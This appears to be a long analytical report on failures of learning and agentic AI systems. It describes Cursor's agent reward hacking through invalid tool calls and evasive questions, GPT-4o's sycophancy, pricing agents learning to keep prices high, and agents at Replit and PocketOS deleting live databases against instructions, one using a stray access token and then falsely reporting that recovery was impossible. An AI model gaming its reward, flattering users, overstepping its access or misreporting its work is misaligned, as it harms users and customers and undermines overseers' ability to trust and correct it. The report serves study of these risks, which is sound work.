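The same account describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent exploited the way Cursor handled tool calls, which the agent often has to make to answer a request, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of solving a task. A valid attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, whereas an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

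The other case was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent received no penalty for code it did not write, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor could not penalise every question, since a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. But nothing in the reward eventually discouraged the agent from asking more questions, and without a correction it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

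Avoiding risky edits can even improve the figures that a company uses to judge its agent. Suppose 80 out of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones. If an agent attempts every request, users keep 72 easy edits and 10 risky ones, or 82% of the total. If it instead answers every risky request with a question, it makes only 80 edits and users keep 72 of them, or 90%. The second agent scores higher despite doing less useful work. Cursor doesn't report that this affected its A/B test, but the share of edits that users keep is hard to interpret without the number of edits.

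### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit a flaw in any part of the system that collects and scores users' reactions, but they argue that it also makes hacking harder to hide. In a simulator, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users want to finish their work and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts developers to a flaw in the system.

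This argument is convincing for some hacks. Jackson and colleagues mention agents that split code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity measure. This would raise an automatic score, but a programmer who has to read the code may well undo it.

Jackson and colleagues state that raising the reward improves the agent if the reward truly captures what users want. The argument depends on that condition, which neither of Cursor's cases met. Staff corrected the agent by looking at the editing rate and rewriting the reward. Unnecessary questions presumably annoyed some users, but their annoyance did not correct the agent.

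Users also can't object to harm they don't notice. An agent might write a login page that works but lets an attacker in. If the programmer keeps the edit, the agent gets a good reward. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may stay hidden for six months. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release nearly 900 versions in that time, all trained on data that counted such edits as successes.

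Other harms don't bother users because they fall on somebody else. A customer who gets a refund on a false claim has no reason to report the mistake. In the refund shop, learning from live customers would strengthen the reward hack, while a simulator with honest customers would at least not encourage it. The unforgiving users Cursor describes protect against work that is visibly bad for them. That protection covers a large part of programming but much less of a refund desk's work.

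Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging a finished result. They would also have more code to review at once and might examine each part less closely. Cursor is also exploring versions adapted to particular organisations or types of work. These could suit their users better, but each would learn from fewer people, who may share the same blind spots.

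### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users had widely complained about uncritical praise and even support for delusions.

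By the definitions used here, GPT-4o was mostly a frozen agent. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, and staff tested each one before deciding whether to release it. But users' ratings of earlier answers helped train the new version, which created a feedback loop even though no version changed its own weights. ChatGPT could also store memories about individual users, which in some cases made the flattery worse.

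OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

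A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If user ratings have a tenth of the main signal's weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 8.5 to 7.9. At three tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 9.7 to 9.5. The order reverses at one quarter. Training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more common, however small the difference.

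OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test appeared to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version.

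OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons of two answers and usage patterns. The update's training had rewarded some of the same reactions, so these results were less independent than they looked, and a favourable result partly showed that the training had worked as designed. Rare failures also barely affect the average rating. If one conversation in 10,000 encourages a delusion, a test with 20,000 conversations will contain only about two.

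OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but had no release gate that checked for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see the update was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

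The rollback was possible because OpenAI still had a recent version that it trusted. Choosing a version to restore is harder with an agent that changes every five hours. Such an agent would have gone through about 24 versions between Thursday and Tuesday. If the reward were flawed, every version trained with it could have the problem to some degree, and the newest harmless version might be weeks old.

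OpenAI then began treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before its general release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

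Long-term satisfaction is a better target but takes longer to measure. Finding out whether people are still glad of some advice after three months takes three months, and OpenAI released major updates more often than that. Like a thumbs-up, satisfaction can also reward a harmful response if the user is happy with it. Letting testers block a release is probably the more useful change, because training did not try to influence their judgement.

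### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The records from Cursor and OpenAI each concern one company's agent and its users. Pricing agents also react to one another, and the best evidence of this from a real market comes from Germany. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, so that drivers can compare prices. Software makers and economists can use the same data.

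Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol prices from January 2016 to December 2018. Machine-learning software for setting these prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a shift. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

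About 30% of stations met this condition. Some will have done so by coincidence, since every station has a week with the strongest evidence of a break, even if it never bought the software. But most of the breaks occurred in mid-2017, when the software was spreading, so the method probably identified many real adopters.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might get a capable new manager who buys the software and also raises margins in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would adopt it. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software or train staff to use it, and its decision should not depend on one station's new manager. This method fails if a brand introduced the software and a new pricing strategy at the same time.

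The effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, depended on competition. Margins did not change by a statistically significant amount at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. They also did not change where there were two stations and only one adopted. Where both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 euro cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices rose by about 4 cents. A brand-wide change of strategy would not easily explain this pattern, because it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

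The size of the increase in margins is less certain than its direction. A 2020 working paper by Assad puts it at 28%. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that identified adopters by four habits instead of three, including responses to oil prices and local weather. That version counted only about 20% of stations as adopters and found an increase of almost 40% where all two or three stations in a market adopted. A talk by Ershov, announced by the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024), gave 30%. The abstract of the published study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, still reports the central finding that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all the stations adopt.

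The 2021 version also contains the main evidence that the software learned to keep prices high. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. From then on, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A program would behave this way if it had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

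The delay may have other explanations. Owners may have needed a year to trust the software with their prices, or its makers may have improved it. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the researchers could observe the higher margins for only about six months in most places. Nobody outside the companies has examined the programs. According to Clark and Ershov, the makers say that their software keeps learning from sales and that most customers let it run without human intervention. It is also unclear whether rival stations used the same product, which might itself have coordinated their prices if they did. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company.

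### Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

Simulations can show whether learning alone could produce this behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two agents sell competing products over many rounds. In each round, the agents simultaneously chose from 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the round before. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

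Each agent uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated long-term profits. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible responses to each, which makes 3,375 entries. After each round, the agent corrects the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The main experiment used a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor δ of 0.95. If the old estimate is 1,800, the profit 95 and the best estimate for the next round 1,900, the new estimate is 0.85 × 1,800 + 0.15 × (95 + 0.95 × 1,900) = 1,815. The agents also have to try prices that look unprofitable, so at first they choose entirely at random. They still do so 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% of the time after a million.

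Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the profit of two sellers who act as a single monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the agents ended up between 70% and 90%. If each seller earned 100 dollars a day under competition and 200 under a joint monopoly, a result of 85% would mean 185 dollars a day each.

Punishment keeps prices high. Suppose one of these sellers undercuts the other and earns 220 dollars that day. The other responds with low prices, and the first earns 110 dollars the next day and 150 the day after, before both return to 185. Undercutting therefore gains the first seller 35 dollars on the first day but loses it 110 over the next two. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, which made later punishment matter much less to the agents, the result fell to 16%. Adding sellers also made cooperation harder, but three sellers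 still reached 64% and four reached 56%.

The simulation reproduces much of the pattern in the petrol data, including the punishment of price cuts and the slow start. It shows that independent learning can lead to high prices without an agreement, but not that this happened in Germany.

### Objections to the pricing studies

The most obvious difficulty is how long the learning takes. At a mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. German petrol prices change about once an hour, so at one round per price change, this would take about 97 years. The agents begin to raise prices well before they settle, and a company can train its software on old data first, but 97 years is still far longer than a one-year delay.

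In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer kind of agent in a similar simulated market. These agents use neural networks, so charging 1.50 euros also changes their estimates for nearby prices, such as 1.51. A Q-learning agent learns nothing about 1.51 from charging 1.50, because it treats each price as a separate case.

| | Petrol stations (Assad and colleagues) | Q-learning agents (Calvano and colleagues) | Newer agents (Frick) |
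|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real markets with two stations | Simulated market with two sellers | Simulated market with two sellers |
| Time needed | About a year before margins rise | About 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one an hour | About 50,000 rounds, or nearly 6 years at one an hour |
| Outcome | Margins about 38% higher | 70% to 90% of the way to monopoly profit | About 30% of the way on average |

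Frick's agents learn much faster but cooperate less reliably. To test whether punishment supported the high prices, Frick forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round. Undercutting failed to pay in 36% of cases (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). In most of the remaining cases, it brought a gain of well under 1%, which a real company might not notice. Even the 36% figure may not reflect collusion, because undercutting failed to pay in 41% of cases after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A lower price gains little in a competitive market, so an agent can pass this test without colluding.

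Critics also doubt that high prices in such simulations always amount to collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and spurious collusion, in which the agents fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. It cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute spurious collusion to insufficient exploration. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) supports this view for agents that can't remember past prices. With enough exploration, their high prices eventually disappear, though very slowly. Drivers pay the same inflated price either way, but the distinction matters for predicting how long high prices will last, since a seller that discovers undercutting is profitable has a reason to do it.

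The result also depends on the learning method. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker and colleagues traced high prices to agents updating only their estimate for the price they just charged. The high prices can disappear if an agent also calculates what it would have earned at every other price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning, the basis of most of these experiments, is widespread in real pricing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) makes a similar point and warns against treating all high algorithmic prices as collusion in the narrow sense.

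Most simulations also pair an agent with a near copy of itself, which *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls highly unrealistic. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels, so the agents had learned to cooperate with one specific rival. The agents then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time their original training took. Pairing different agents doesn't always make them compete harder, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* also finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

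These objections weaken the claim that ordinary pricing software will reliably learn to collude. They apply less to the petrol study, which measured margins in real markets and did not assume any particular learning method. The study is fairly good evidence that prices rise when all local rivals automate their pricing. Its evidence that learning caused the increase is weaker and rests mainly on the one-year delay.

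### Flawed rewards

In these cases, continued learning could cause harm through a flawed reward, a feedback loop, drift or adaptation to other learning agents. Tests before release are most useful for catching flawed rewards, provided they measure the right behaviour.

Cursor's broken tool calls would barely affect a benchmark score that counts solved tasks, because the agent made them on tasks it would probably have failed anyway. Counting invalid calls would have revealed them immediately. OpenAI could also have detected much of the flattery before release by giving the model bad business plans or false beliefs and checking whether it agreed, though its testers noticed something wrong without such a test.

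Cursor's agent learned its tricks from live rewards, so the first version released might have passed every check. Cursor's tests of each new version should therefore include measures that aren't part of the reward, such as the number of edits or a tester's opinion.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop can make a small flaw grow. When Cursor's agent avoided risky edits, it produced fewer examples from which to learn how to make them well. A flattering chatbot can create a similar loop by driving away users who dislike flattery. Suppose half of 1,000 users enjoy flattery and half dislike it. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each month, about 368 and 131 remain after six months. The share who enjoy flattery has risen from 50% to 74%, so the remaining users rate flattery more highly on average, although nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI doesn't report such a shift, and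 its rollback came too soon for one to develop.

A simulator can reveal a loop like this if its users can leave. A short A/B test is less suitable, because few users leave in the first week and the average rating may rise as they leave. The company would have to follow everyone who started the test, including those who stopped using the product. A loop can also run through an agent's memory, as it did in Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent.

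### Drift

Conditions can also change for reasons other than the agent's own actions. OpenAI observed that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this use. Flattery that is only irritating when someone is planning a holiday can be dangerous when they ask whether to stop taking medication.

If a company reports test results separately for each kind of use, it can calculate how much a change in use would matter, even though no test can show in advance how people will use a system next year. The overall average isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1% of ordinary conversations and 11% of personal ones. If 2% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is 1.2%. If that share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 3%, although the chatbot itself is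 unchanged.

Continued learning is partly a response to drift, since an agent that learns from recent users can adapt to what they now want. But it also makes the cause of a decline in performance harder to identify. A frozen agent starts to fail only when its surroundings change, while a learning agent may fail because of a change in its surroundings, its latest update, or both.

### Adaptation to other learning agents

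Tests before release are weakest when several agents learn from one another. Each agent's learning changes the conditions the others face, and a company usually can't obtain a copy of its rival's software to test against. A canary release doesn't solve this. In the petrol study, margins stayed the same when only one of two stations adopted the software. A chain that tried it at one station next to a rival without it would have seen no change in margins, and could not have foreseen that they would rise once the rival bought similar software.

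Higher margins would not have failed a release gate anyway. The seller's reward is profit, so the software works from the seller's point of view. Customers bear the cost, and people designing a test to protect the seller have no reason to measure it.

Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could run pricing programs through simulated scenarios and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such tests could detect a fixed rule or a habit the program has already learned, but a new learning program may not have the habit yet. Even Calvano and colleagues' trained agents charged much lower prices for a while when they faced a new rival. An authority would have to let the simulation run long enough for cooperation to develop, or test the program again after a year of real use, ideally against the programs its rivals are using by then.

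## Incident reports from live systems and tests

The German petrol study needed three years of prices to detect a change that built up slowly. Other failures happen in seconds or minutes, and those affected often publish detailed accounts within days. The best-documented cases show little or no sign that the system learned from its own results. They are still relevant to learning agents, which depend on the same databases, access keys and rollback procedures as other software.

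### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the app's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that Replit used the same database for development and live use, and Lemkin did not know this.

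Lemkin had ordered a freeze on code changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the order was only text in the agent's instructions, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. Lemkin discovered the data loss himself. When he looked for a way to recover the data, the agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit could not roll back a database.

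Both statements were false. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin announced on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but a Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* also credits the service's checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project. The spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated, giving a plausible but false answer, and that Replit now makes it search the company's documentation first. A customer who believed such an answer might have given up on data that a few clicks would restore.

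The technology news site The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks that include database changes, that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, and that "production" was an inflated term for a quickly built pet project. These are fair reasons to doubt how much harm the deletion did, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it happened and called it unacceptable.

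Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. According to Replit's later documentation, the agent can edit the development database, and changes to its structure carry over to the live database when the user publishes the app. If the agent has deleted a column of customer addresses, publishing could delete it from the live data too. SaaStr also doubted that a new planning mode, in which the agent can only discuss changes, would enforce a freeze.

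### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent in Cursor's code editor deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting the volume.

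To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deleting live data. The agent deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume with a single request. This took nine seconds, and Railway's software did not ask for confirmation.

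Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and e-mails. The payment provider kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

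Railway did recover the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one. No data stayed lost, but Monday's recovery came too late for Saturday's customers, so the incident still did lasting damage.

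Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Both have an interest in their version, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. They agree on the most important part, that an agent found a powerful token and used it for an immediate deletion.

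When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, though Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model can write a convincing explanation afterward that has little to do with how it arrived at the action. Replit's agent sounded just as certain when it was wrong about the backups. Railway's record of the request is better evidence, though it shows only what the agent did.

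The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stresses that the agent did not run on Composer, the model Cursor updates from users' reactions, so the incident provides no evidence about the risks of live training.

### Knight Capital's old code

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated an older failure, at the stockbroker Knight Capital, in much more detail. Knight's automated order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It followed fixed instructions and did not learn. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the mistakes behind the failure went back nine years.

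| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not test Power Peg again |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician misses one of the eight |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before trading starts |
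| 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | The market opens |
| About 45 minutes of faulty trading | Knight sends millions of unwanted orders before it manages to stop them |

The new code served a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. Orders for this programme carried a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. The marker started the new code on seven servers, where it worked correctly, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer registered when an order was filled and so kept trading. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, about 10 million a minute while the fault lasted.

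Knight had installed the code in stages, but the exchange's programme did not open until the last stage was over. The earlier stages could therefore hardly have tested the new code on the orders it was meant for. They limited the number of servers with the new software, but did not produce the evidence expected from a canary release.

Senior staff noticed a huge position building up when the market opened. The position was in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars, but the monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the trading. Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so they started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

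OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o to a version that people had been using a few days earlier. Knight's rollback restored code that nobody had used since 2003, but left the new kind of order in place. Rolling back one component is safe only if the old version can still handle what the rest of the system sends it. Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault, but it had no written guidance on when to do so. After disconnecting it, Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

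The SEC concluded that a second technician could have found the missed server by checking the installation. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Zillow's overpriced homes

Knight's software plainly did something its owners did not want, but Zillow's losses are harder to explain because a high offer for a house may be a mistake or a deliberate bet. Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It based its offers partly on an algorithm, and an offer could be profitable only if Zillow correctly forecast what the house would sell for some months later.

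In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but still planned to buy under existing contracts. A fallback controller could have taken over new offers immediately, but it could not have cancelled those contracts.

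Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous* attributes the failure to Covid-19, which confounded the model's predictions. On this reading, the model suffered from drift. Frequent retraining would have helped only a little, because it takes months to learn what a house will sell for. At its third-quarter pace, Zillow would have bought more than 19,000 homes in half a year, before it knew the results of the first purchases.

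Mind Matters (2021) puts more of the blame on the algorithm, which lacked much of what homeowners and estate agents know. Suppose a pricing program has the same data on two houses, but one has damp walls and is worth 380,000 dollars, while the other is worth 420,000. An offer of 400,000 for each is right on average, but only the owner of the damp house accepts, so the company overpays by 20,000 dollars. A test on past sales could miss this problem because those records include both kinds of house, while the company mainly buys the worse kind.

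Investors who sued Zillow claim instead that managers overrode the model. In *Zillow Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company thought its model's offers were too low for the market at the time, causing it to miss its purchase targets. According to the court's summary of the claims in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), managers then raised the model's offers by as much as 7% under a programme called Project Ketchup, which was meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. An anonymous employee quoted by Inman (2021) said that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50% to 60%.

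A rough calculation shows that such increases could have caused most of the write-down if managers had added the full 7% every time. Zillow's revenue from home sales in the third quarter was about 387,000 dollars per home, and 7% of that is about 27,000. The write-down was about 31,000 dollars for each home bought in the quarter. However, the investors' 7% figure is a maximum, and Zillow disputes their account of the evidence.

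The courts have not decided whether the forecasts or the managers caused the losses. A judge allowed the investors to sue as a group in 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports. In an August 2026 brief, Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court to review it. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the algorithm's original offer, the price paid and the eventual sale price for each house. Both could have contributed, since a company that adds several per cent to every offer has less margin to absorb a forecast that is too high.

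### Tests with live connections

In 2026, AI developers disclosed tests in which their agents reached real outside systems because the developers had not isolated the test environments. A test can do harm if it is connected to live systems. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but it could access a file containing the key to the live database. Lemkin thought he was developing an app, but the development version used the same database as the finished one.

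Test data can also end up in live use. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill. When the market opened on Monday, one trading desk was still using this data by mistake, and its system generated automated price quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to the checklist for such drills but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

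In the refund shop, a simulated customer can receive real money if the agent's software holds a working key to the payment service. Telling the agent that it is in shadow mode and must not pay anyone is not a reliable safeguard, as Lemkin's failed instructions in capital letters showed. The shop can instead give the agent a key that the payment service rejects, and check before the trial that a one-cent payment fails. This is especially important for a learning agent that tries unusual actions to gather data, because it may use a connection that earlier versions did not.

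### Missing cases and hindsight

Incident reports show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the deployments in which nothing went wrong. Ten deleted databases would be alarming among 1,000 projects but remarkably few among ten million. So the reports can't show whether coding agents delete live data more often than human programmers do.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin was already posting daily about his project, and Crane wanted to warn other companies and invited reporters to contact him. A company that restores a backup within an hour has little reason to tell anyone. The SEC could demand Knight's records, but most incidents have no such investigator, so the public has to rely on accounts from the customer and the supplier.

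The databases that researchers use to count incidents can retain early errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by AI, lists "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* uses the same phrase for the Replit case, although the rollback worked. A researcher relying on these two entries could therefore count two permanent losses when there were none.

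Causes also look clearer in hindsight. Knight had not designed messages like its 97 e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, though they now look like an obvious warning. If similar messages arrived on ordinary mornings, the 97 would hardly have stood out. Zillow's high share of accepted offers looks like proof of overpaying because the company later lost money. If house prices had risen faster than it forecast, investors might have admired the same purchases.

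## Studies and surveys of human oversight

People were watching when several of these systems went wrong, including senior staff at Knight and testers at OpenAI, who noticed signs of trouble but did not prevent the harm. Yet every legal regime for AI relies on human oversight as a safeguard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The protection it gives depends on what the overseer has to do. Researchers can partly measure that protection by planting errors and counting how many people find them.

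### Four forms of oversight

| Form | In the refund shop | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk confirms every refund before the shop pays it | Time for each case, the evidence behind it and freedom to refuse |
| Handling escalated cases | A clerk decides the claims that the agent passes on | Skill with unusual claims, and an agent that recognises them |
| Approving each new version | A manager decides whether Sunday's retrained agent goes live | Tests of the right behaviour, and time to study the results |
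| Watching with the power to stop | A supervisor follows the payouts and can bring back the old program | Early warning, authority and a switch that works |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a common division of human oversight into three types. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. "On the loop" covers both handling cases the agent escalates and watching the system for problems. When the agent chooses which cases to escalate, the person handling them never sees the mistakes it is confident about. Someone watching the system has to notice problems without being alerted.

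The faster an agent acts, the less a supervisor can prevent by watching it. The shop's agent decides a claim every 43 seconds on average, so it makes about 28 more decisions if a supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The shop can probably tolerate that, but PocketOS's deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it by watching.

Approving versions requires the fewest decisions from a manager, but each one matters more. A manager who accepts Sunday's version accepts the roughly 14,000 decisions it makes over the following week. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, the manager would have to decide on nearly five versions a day, some of them at night.

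When a person steps in also matters. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, lists badly placed approval gates, workload and missing information among the things that weaken human review. If the refund agent promises a customer 60 dollars before a clerk sees the claim, the clerk can refuse only by breaking the shop's promise. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* advises companies to decide, before expanding a pilot, who owns an agent's output and which exceptions go to a person.

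### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students in a simple flight simulation overlooked problems that the automation failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. Participants were less likely to correct the system's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. The shop would risk the same problem if a clerk could approve a refund with one click but had to write a paragraph to refuse it.

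Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

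Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In all but six of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In half of the cases, participants never produced evidence that could reveal the error, and in five others they produced it but did not realise what it meant.

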